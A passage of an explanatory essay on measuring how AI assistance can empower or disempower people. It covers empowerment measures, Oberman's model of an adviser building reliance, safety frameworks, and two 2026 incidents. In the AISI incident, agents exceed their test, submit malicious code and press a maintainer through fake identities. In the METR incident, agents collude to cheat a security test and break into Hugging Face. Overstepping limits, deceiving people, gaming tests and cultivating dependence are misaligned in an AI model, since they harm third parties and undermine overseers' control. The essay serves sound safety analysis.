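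The inequalities do not hold in reverse. A threatened porter who wants the gate shut might refuse to open it and lose his job. An observer would then learn exactly what he wanted, which is 1 bit of goal revelation. His empowerment is also 1 bit because he can still choose whether the gate opens. But his individual power is 0 because he can't keep the gate shut without losing his job.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an assistant chooses between two interfaces for a person with four possible goals and three time steps. One interface has seven switches that are unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface lets the person attain any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which gives only 13 histories, or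 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the interface with the useless switches.

Maximising goal revelation would not be safe either. Suppose that an interface with two buttons gives people what they ask for 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same failure whichever button they press. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, so that each button produces what the other should, goal revelation doesn't change, because an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what people wanted, even though nobody gets it.

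The researchers also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated states, divided into groups of 50. Each state had eight actions and five possible outcomes, all of which counted as goals. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the average floor was 0.274 bits. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the groups, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Both rates are far above the 2% expected by chance, but too low to treat the measures as interchangeable. The setup also made agreement more likely, because it contained no useless switches or crossed wires.

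### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that helps its user may make things worse for somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes experiments with a simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a grid of 25 cells. Boxes blocked the way, and whenever the user or the bystander reached a goal, a new one appeared elsewhere. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps and others to infer the user's goal and help with it, without including the bystander in either objective.

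The bystander counted as disempowered by the assistant if the bystander's total effective empowerment over the run was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened with each type of assistant in 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
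| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The researchers suspect that the 96% result arose because an assistant focused on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The other assistant may not have had this incentive because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. One that could move any box had more ways to help its user without getting in the bystander's way.

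The other percentages are harder to interpret. The definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so a rate near half does not show that assistants did bystanders more harm than good overall. The rates also depend on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant left it there. A random assistant might have moved the box by accident, so the trained one counted as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander had lost nothing compared with having no assistant at all. Using a measure of what people can achieve to attribute a loss to an AI therefore requires first deciding what the AI should have done instead.

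The researchers also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared it with the user-only assistant in 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

With a simple sum, a large gain for the user can still outweigh a loss to the bystander. Heitzig and Potham's total is stricter when there are only two people. If both have at least 1 bit of individual power and ξ is 1, freezing the bystander so that they have 0 bits lowers the total at that moment, however much the user gains. An AI that used this total could still freeze the bystander for a few steps if doing so gave both people enough power later. Nobody has yet reported testing the total on these layouts.

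## An adviser whose advice people come to follow

Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on a prediction of how the AI will behave. Adam Oberman, of McGill University, instead asks what people can still achieve no matter how the AI behaves. In his August 2026 model, the AI can only give advice. Researchers have long suggested using powerful AI systems as "oracles" that only answer questions, because people can always ignore an answer. But people who use an adviser for long enough may get used to following its advice.

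In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows the route turn by turn and could not find the way alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

### Influence as a habit

The *influence coefficient*, ε, is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

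xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) × T₀(xₜ) + εₜ × D(xₜ, mₜ)

Here xₜ is the current state and mₜ is the message. T₀ gives the probabilities of the next state if the person acts alone, D gives them if the person follows the message, and "~" means that the next state is a random draw from the mixture. For the driver, T₀ describes the route they had in mind and D describes the recommended turn.

Influence then changes from one round to the next. Part of it fades, and the message may build more:

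εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) × εₜ + η(mₜ) × (1 − εₜ)

Here δ is the share of influence that fades each round, and η(m) is how strongly message m builds reliance. Suppose the driver follows 20% of the directions, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1. Influence rises to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27 in the next round. If every message builds reliance at this rate, influence levels off at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds. If the messages stop building reliance, influence shrinks by 5% a round.

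The second equation doesn't quite fit the story about the driver, who stopped checking because the directions were good. In the equation, reliance depends on how much a message cultivates it, not on the quality of the advice. Oberman chose this deliberately because he wants results that hold however good or bad the advice is, and he calls the equation a caricature.

### What the person can guarantee

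Oberman uses one notion of power for the person and another for the adviser. The person's power is the value they can still guarantee for a goal u:

W(x, ε) = max over the person's plans of [min over the adviser's messages of the value of u]

The person chooses the best plan assuming that the adviser will send the worst possible messages, with ε held fixed. In the simplest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and would always choose the hard one if left alone. If the adviser recommends the easy task, the person does it with probability ε, so the person can guarantee only 1 − ε per round on average.

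The adviser's power is how far it can move events from the person's default course. Oberman compares how often each state and action occurs with and without the adviser, giving less weight to later rounds, and takes the largest difference that any messages could produce. Within a single round, this difference is at most ε. The measure counts the ability to ruin a journey as much as the ability to improve it, which is reasonable when measuring a threat. But it doesn't reflect how bad the result is, so sending a driver down a parallel street can count as much as sending them off a bridge.

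He needs two notions because people want to know what they can still secure, while the danger from an adviser lies in what it could change. A single measure might count the person's own resourcefulness as the adviser's, or leave out a message that changes nothing now but closes off options.

Guaranteed value also counts power that nobody uses. Suppose a porter wants to keep the gate shut and also keep his job. If he refuses a traveller's request, his chances are as follows.

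| What the traveller can do if the porter refuses | Porter's chance, given how the traveller will behave | Chance the porter can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Have him dismissed, but never would | 1 | 0 |
| Have him dismissed, and would | 0 | 0 |

Heitzig and Potham's formula uses the middle column, where a porter under no threat has the same score as one who depends on a traveller's good nature. Their scores differ in the last column. Oberman links this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if they never do.

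The minimum doesn't exactly match non-domination, because it covers everything the traveller could do, including a dismissal that a court would reliably reverse. To measure non-domination, a researcher would have to include the court in the model.

### Are the objections to POWER and empowerment fair?

Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting.

1. It must not depend on a probability distribution over goals, since the person has one goal.
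2. It must measure the ability to make outcomes different, rather than how good the outcomes already are.
3. It must be zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and match the power of an agent that acts directly when the person always complies.
4. It must allow a subtraction that gives the person's loss as one number, the gap between what they could attain at the start and what they attain now.

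He finds that POWER, which averages attainable utility over many goals, fails the first two, because it needs a distribution over goals and can count luck as power. Empowerment, which measures how far an agent's actions determine what it observes, fails the fourth, because it is expressed in bits rather than in what people can attain.

The first objection is fair for Oberman's purpose, but he avoids a distribution over goals by assuming that the person's goal is known, whereas POWER is meant for agents whose goals nobody knows. He can also drop that assumption, but then, like Tarsney, he has to leave many pairs of positions unranked, such as being wealthy but housebound and poor but mobile.

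Oberman's objection about luck also applies to his own measure. A traveller who only wants to get in can guarantee a 0.9 chance of entry at the lock, and the same chance at a gate that ignores requests and opens nine times in ten. When Oberman calculates a loss, he removes this luck by subtracting what the person can guarantee from what they could attain without the adviser. A similar subtraction corrects POWER.

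Oberman's argument rules out empowerment as a measure of the person's loss, but not as a measure of the adviser's power. He needs both of his own measures to meet the four conditions, relying on the adviser's power for the third and the person's power for the fourth. On its own, his measure of the adviser's power gives no more information than empowerment does about what people can attain. The capacity of the channel from the adviser's messages to the person's actions would also be zero if the messages had no effect.

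### Why more influence never helps the person's guarantee

Oberman proves that, for every goal, more influence for the adviser either lowers what the person can guarantee or leaves it unchanged. He assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, including what they were about to do anyway. He calls this assumption Echo.

An adviser with 50% influence can then imitate one with 20% by sending the weaker adviser's messages 40% of the time and otherwise recommending what the person was already going to do. The person follows the weaker adviser's messages in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases. The stronger adviser can therefore do anything the weaker one can, so the worst it can do is at least as bad.

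Echo is plausible for a chatbot that can write almost any text. Without Echo, influence can leave an adviser worse off. For example, an adviser that wants someone to do A but can only say "do B" does better if that person ignores it.

The guarantee can fall by at most ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the influence and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and each round is worth at most 1, the most anyone can attain is 10. An influence of 5% could then lower the guarantee by up to 0.05/0.01 = 5, half of that maximum, because one bad turn can spoil every later round.

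### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

An adviser with the power to build reliance may have no reason to do so. Oberman supposes that its reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on it approve more readily because they second-guess it less:

reward = approval for the message + α × ε

The adviser can answer as helpfully as possible, which builds no reliance, or send a cultivating message, such as a flattering one. A cultivating message costs c in immediate approval. If influence starts at zero, the message raises it by η, which adds αη to the next reward and a shrinking amount to each later one. Counting the discount, the total gain is αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), which is more than c when

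γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

An adviser less patient than this always does best by answering, while a more patient one with the same reward does best by cultivating reliance, at least at first. Oberman therefore thinks safety tests should consider what an assistant is disposed to do and how long its memory and its relationship with a user will last.

In his worked example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and influence doesn't fade. The threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91, so an adviser with γ at 0.95 cultivates reliance in an unlimited relationship. Suppose instead that influence returns to zero after each session. In a session of fifteen rounds, a cultivating first message can pay off in the fourteen that follow:

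0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This gain is less than the cost of 0.1, and later messages gain even less because fewer rounds remain, so the best adviser never cultivates. A sixteenth round raises the gain from the first message to about 0.102, which makes that message worth sending.

The behaviour changes abruptly, but the effect is tiny. Only the first of the sixteen messages cultivates, and influence rises to 1%. The calculated effects are larger for longer sessions.

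| Rounds before influence returns to zero | Cultivating messages | Highest influence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 27 | 24% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

### What a cap and a reset protect

A developer might test the adviser before release and find that people mostly ignore it. The developer might also check that no message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of influence. The first equation makes a larger shift impossible, so every message passes this check, and influence can still keep rising.

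A *cap* keeps influence below a fixed level throughout the relationship, whatever the adviser does. It limits how much of their guarantee people can lose from any point on, but it can't undo earlier losses. Suppose someone would permanently lose their savings by following one bad recommendation. If influence is capped at 5% and the adviser makes this recommendation every round, the person has a 60% chance of still having their savings after ten rounds and less than a 1% chance after a hundred. The adviser may also still gain by building influence up to the cap.

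A *reset* returns influence to a starting level at regular intervals. If that level is zero and the intervals are short enough, cultivating influence is no longer worthwhile for the adviser. But a reset doesn't limit influence directly. Someone who starts every session ready to follow 80% of the advice is still exposed to the adviser's influence, and a very persuasive adviser could build a lot of influence within one session.

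Neither safeguard restores lost skills. A driver who has forgotten the way won't remember it just by ignoring the assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that even brief help made people give up sooner and do worse when they then worked without it. The study tested people immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

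### How much power-over the model captures

Suppose an adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person loses nothing, but can still guarantee only 1 − ε per round. They would follow harmful advice just as readily, so guaranteed value reflects domination even when the adviser is kind.

Oberman's overall index of disempowerment is zero for this adviser. The index sums the damage already done and the fall in the guarantee, then subtracts a credit for an adviser that behaves better than the worst case. Here the credit exactly cancels the fall, so anyone interested in domination would need to look at the guarantee separately.

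The model does not include changes in what people want, which Oberman leaves for future work. Baumann and Cramer counted changing what someone wants as one of the three ways of having power over them. An adviser that slowly persuaded a person to prefer the easy task would get its way even in rounds when the person ignored its advice.

The model also leaves out people who reason about the advice. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that such people can guarantee themselves at least as much as those who never use the messages in their own plans, so his limits overstate their loss. He doesn't know whether their guarantee also falls steadily as the adviser's influence grows. But people's reasoning can also help the adviser. If the adviser falsely reported that a bridge was closed, a driver who never simply obeys might still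 change route. With ε at zero, the model would give the adviser no power over that driver.

Finally, ε doesn't show why people comply. Two drivers who follow the same share of directions have the same ε, even if one could switch the assistant off at any time and the other could not bring themselves to do so. The willing porter and the porter who fears dismissal would also have the same ε. The table of guarantees distinguished between porters only because it included what the traveller could do to them.

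### Do people come to rely on AI advice?

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The rate was 77.7% when the model had personal information about the participants and 73.6% when it didn't. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

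These figures aren't estimates of ε, because they rely on what people reported and include advice to do things they would have done anyway. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) measured movement towards the advice more directly, in a pension experiment where 400 people chose a portfolio before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Each extra point of distance from the recommendation at the start was associated with an extra 0.925 points at the end, so people who began far from the advice mostly stayed far from it.

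The evidence on whether reliance grows with use is mixed. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days, and their willingness to take its advice rose slightly with each session. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a three-week study of 1,364 people, found no increase in their intention to act on the advice, although those talking to a flattering or neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood by it.

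Both studies give reason to doubt that wiping an assistant's memory resets its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, and people still felt more understood over time. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people became more willing to take advice even when their chatbot remembered nothing. This makes sense, because users keep their habits after the memory is erased. A break from using AI may work better. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who took a break from AI still reported using it less two weeks after the break ended, although the fall in their recorded use was not statistically significant.

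Oberman's assumption that cultivating reliance lowers approval may also be wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, who rated flattering advice 9% higher in quality than advice from an AI that told them they were in the wrong, and were 13% more willing to use the flattering model again. Comparing flattery with criticism may have exaggerated the difference, but when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose the flattering one. If flattery builds both reliance and approval, c is negative and cultivating reliance is worthwhile however short the session, so no reset could remove the incentive.

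People can also resist advice they usually follow. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost stopped people from admitting they didn't know an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. A researcher who estimated ε from the unpaid answers would have mistaken some unwillingness to disagree for an inability to disagree, and so underestimated what these people could guarantee when the outcome mattered to them.

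## Should AI safety limit what an AI can do or its power over people?

A cap on an adviser's influence limits its power over people. Attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, limits what the agent can do. Heitzig and Potham's objective has the AI protect what people can do, without directly limiting the AI's abilities or its power over people. Developers can combine these approaches, but every restriction has drawbacks, and a restriction on the wrong kind of power may have large drawbacks and prevent little harm.

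### How AI power could disempower people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. *Domination* is being under an AI system's illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a flourishing life, for example because food, shelter or company is out of reach. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

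Bales argues that one side can gain power-to without the other losing any, because only illegitimate power-over always has a loser. A scientist who cures cancer, for example, may gain a lot of power-to from the profits, and the patients gain some too. This leaves a gap in the common argument that people will end up with less power because capable AI systems will seek it and one side's gain is always the other's loss. Researchers expect these systems to seek power because it helps with almost any goal, but that expectation is about power-to, which both sides can gain.

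Two longer arguments avoid this mistake. The first is that an AI system might seek power over people because it can use their labour or because they might switch it off. The second is that it might reduce people's power-to by acquiring and using its own, for instance by taking resources they need.

The argument about labour and switching off works best for AI systems of intermediate ability. A weak system could not control people, while a very strong one might not need their work or face any threat from them. Bales calls this middle range a Goldilocks zone and thinks it may not exist. Even a system within it might do better by trading with people than by coercing them, since people could retaliate, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

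People may be neither useful nor threatening to an extremely capable system, but it could still harm them by taking resources. How many resources it needs depends on its goal. A trading system that only has to decide within a minute whether to buy a share needs few, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, could always use more. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have such unlimited goals, and he calls the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative.

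### Limiting what an AI can do

Limiting an AI's ability is attractive mainly because it guards against many kinds of harm. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney lists several reasons why a superhuman, power-seeking agent might be catastrophic. People might lose their own power. The agent might achieve a goal that is terrible for them, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might kill or enslave them so that they could not threaten it. Of these, only enslavement clearly requires control over what people do. An agent unable to do great harm would be safe in all these cases, whatever it wanted.

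Limits on what an AI can do are also easier to write down. An engineer can withhold a network connection or a payment account without defining coercion or modeling the people the AI deals with. Control over people usually requires money, information or the means to carry out a threat, so withholding these reduces that control too.

Limiting what an AI can do can also make it less useful. In 2026, AI systems settled many well-known open problems in mathematics, which took exceptional ability but gave them no control over anyone. A limit strict enough to rule out that ability would also have prevented the proofs. Developers can avoid much of this loss by limiting ableness instead, since a system doesn't need a bank account or an open internet connection to prove a theorem. This is harder with an assistant that repairs a company's servers, because the access it needs for that work also makes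 it dangerous.

A more serious objection is that a system can control people with hardly any ability to act directly. Oberman's adviser only sends messages, so a list of its permissions would make it look almost powerless. Persuasion is an ability too, so a thorough limit would cover it. But that limit would need a model of people after all, because nobody can tell how persuasive a message is without knowing how people respond to it.

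Tarsney's proof that many positions cannot be ranked by power is also a problem for regulators. For example, a system with a large budget but no internet access might rank neither above nor below one with internet access but no budget. A regulator comparing them would then have to judge which uses of power are dangerous, and would probably have to mention people in doing so.

### Limiting power over people

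*A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) gives a reason to single out control over people. Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom or what, whereas discussions of AI tend to treat control as good because it keeps us safe. Self-control can be good in itself, as part of a person's autonomy or dignity, and we admire a violinist's control of the violin. Control over another adult is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. If Nyholm is right, an AI system that ran people's lives would wrong them even if it ran them well, and limiting its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, would not remove that wrong.

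Nyholm makes an exception for parents and children, but he needs more, since a conductor can direct an orchestra without wronging anyone. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. A limit should therefore target *illegitimate* control rather than all control over people.

That makes the limit harder to apply. Suppose an AI system grows rich and pays its workers good wages because their work serves its own goals. Bales finds two views of such a case in Allen's writing. On the first, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it in order to benefit them, so the system dominates its workers. On the second, it does not dominate them as long as they benefit. Bales prefers the first, stricter view, but to apply it, an inspector would have to find out what the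 system was aiming at, which is often much harder to establish than what it did.

A cap on an AI's influence would also restrict everyday help, because a health assistant that persuades a patient to take his medicine may change his behaviour just as much as one that persuades him to buy a useless supplement. A narrower rule, such as a ban on threats, lies and false identities, can work better because it allows honest persuasion and inspectors can often check for violations in a log. The ban would still permit flattery, or a careful selection of true facts that leaves the patient with a false impression.

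Limits on power over people also leave out harm that doesn't depend on anyone's choices. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that people who plant trees or poison forests change the conditions in which later generations live. An AI system that polluted a river would do the same without giving anyone an order.

### When the gap in ability is the problem

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that a wide enough gap in ability is itself a source of domination. He imagines a constitution that gives a limited task, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty, to an AI system far more capable than any human institution. People keep the legal right to override or dissolve the system, and Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He judges it by Pettit's standard of non-domination, under which good behaviour alone is not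 enough.

Rost compares this system with a central bank. Legislators don't set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors and change its mandate. These checks work because legislators can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If a system were far more capable than its overseers, they could not follow its reasons, assess its results or effectively contest its decisions, so checks that normally back each other up would all fail together. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform the institution, but Rost thinks there is nothing to reform when the domination comes from the gap in ability.

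If Rost is right, limits on ability and limits on power over people are nearly the same for very capable systems in positions of authority. People could escape domination only by making the system less capable, taking away its authority or becoming better able to oversee it. Rost suggests that several AI systems checking each other might also help.

His argument doesn't show that ability is enough for domination. A system that can only produce proofs for a computer to check can't interfere with anyone, even if it is far better at mathematics than any human. Rost's treaty system has authority as well as ability, and the authority gives it the opportunity to interfere. The gap in ability explains why people might be unable to take that authority back.

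A critic might say that Rost gets his result by judging a superhuman system against standards designed for rough equals. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, since central banks largely meet the standard for accountability while emergency powers do less well. This shows that the standards can tell good human arrangements from bad ones, but not that they suit a case where equality is impossible. Rost himself thinks that non-domination would need new theory for that case.

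### Protecting what people can do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with people's goals instead of the AI's power. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whereas most writers use "loss of control" to mean that people lose control of an AI system. Control over his land isn't enough for a farmer who can't cook, because he will go hungry even after a great harvest.

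Chin and colleagues' definition excludes goals that are certain to be met anyway, so wanting the sun to rise gives nobody control over it. It also includes the ability to *set* goals, which Heitzig and Potham's formula does not measure. For example, a porter trained from childhood to love opening gates achieves everything he wants. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, it also matters whether he could change his goals, although that is hard to measure.

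Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a faulty scheduling system that stopped a city's food deliveries would reduce the residents' control without giving anyone else more. People can also keep control of what matters to them without directing the AI, just as passengers can get where they want to go without driving the train.

Protecting what people can do therefore covers threats that the other approaches may miss. One is that a group of people could use obedient AI systems to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes another, in which nobody seizes power. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, because voting and consumer choice would steer them less effectively. For example, a government that didn't need its citizens' work or taxes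 would have less reason to listen to them. This loss of influence could happen even if every AI system involved stayed within its permissions and dealt honestly with everyone.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to an AI that shares our aims could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Doing so might even increase our effective control. Much of this fits the definition of control as setting and achieving goals. Someone who lets an AI manage her savings and gets better results has gained control if she can still decide what the money is for and take the job back. But the objection does not justify a handover that people cannot reverse. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's warning that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

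Protecting what individuals can do may not protect humanity's collective influence. Bales imagines a future in which people keep the Earth and live well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might score highly on a measure of what they can achieve in their own lives, but humanity would have no say in most of what civilisation became. Bales leaves it partly open whether this would count as disempowerment.

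A bigger practical problem is that by the time anyone can measure a fall in what people can do, the system responsible may be too entrenched to remove. Developers can, however, restrict a system's access before it has harmed anyone. So a measure of what people can do works better as a standard for choosing and judging other limits than as the only safeguard.

### Two incidents in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that some of its test agents had acted against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026). The agents' task was to break into simulated networks, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software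 project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The other incident was a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a security test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. They gained access by technical means and did not have to command anyone.

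Here is how each approach would apply to these incidents and to the mathematical proofs.

| What the AI did | Limiting what it can do | Limiting its power over people | Protecting what people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved an open problem | A strict limit on ability prevents it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Pressed a maintainer through fake identities | Blocking internet access prevents it | Forbids it | Counts it if deception spoils the maintainer's choice |
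| Broke into Hugging Face | Effective isolation prevents it | Mostly misses it | Counts it if the goals include keeping data private |

The maintainer was in much the same position as the porter at the gate, because the code needed a person's approval to get in. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It tried to influence the maintainer to finish its task, which fits the view that control over people is often a means to power-to. A ban on false identities would have covered this tactic, but not the agent's attempt to leave hidden instructions for other AI systems to carry out. Blocking internet access would have stopped both, and AISI is now building tighter network controls. But in this case the code was kept out because the maintainer could refuse it, and AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

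The incident is weak evidence about how much power the model had. The model failed to persuade one maintainer, but it might have persuaded a less careful one. The conditions were also too unusual to tell how often it would try elsewhere. Because of a mistake in the instructions, some agents wrongly believed they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits.

AISI could not determine whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. Nobody had specifically told it not to manipulate them. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary because the models' developers had already trained them to behave well. The incident suggests that a developer who wants to limit a model's power over people should not rely on that general training alone.

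The Hugging Face agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to Greenblatt. One of the most severe examples he found was a proposed code change with a misleading description. But the agents did influence one another. Some recruited others to end their runs early, giving up their chance of success, to collect information for the group. A measure that counted only power over people would not include this influence.

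Their cooperation also shows a weakness in limits on ability. Within hours after one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of agents were using the same method. Anyone who had tested the agents one at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

### What safety frameworks cover

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks describing the dangers they look for in their models, and Chin and colleagues summarise how some of these companies address loss of control. Meta's framework focuses on whether the company can understand and oversee its models, and on abilities that could interfere with this, such as noticing when someone is monitoring them. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that could undermine human control. The South Korean company NAVER reviews its models' abilities whenever their performance improves greatly, while xAI measures tendencies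 such as deception and sycophancy.

Much of this is about people's power over the AI, which is different from keeping the AI from having power over people. A company with perfect control of a very persuasive model may gain a great deal of power over everyone who uses it. Nyholm's point about who controls whom applies to the company as much as to the model.

Companies have also disagreed about whether persuasion belongs in these frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the categories its framework tracks, preferring to handle it through other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

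The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both kinds of power. It specifies four risks for every provider of the most advanced models to assess. Two of them, help with weapons of mass destruction and with cyberattacks, concern what a model enables someone to do. The third, harmful manipulation, concerns power over people. The fourth, loss of control, is mainly about whether people can still direct a model or shut it down.

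The four risks do not include a gradual decline in what people can do for themselves, although the code also requires providers to look for other risks to society. To assess that decline, a provider would have to test people as well as models, for example by checking how well hospital staff manage on a day when their AI assistant is switched off.
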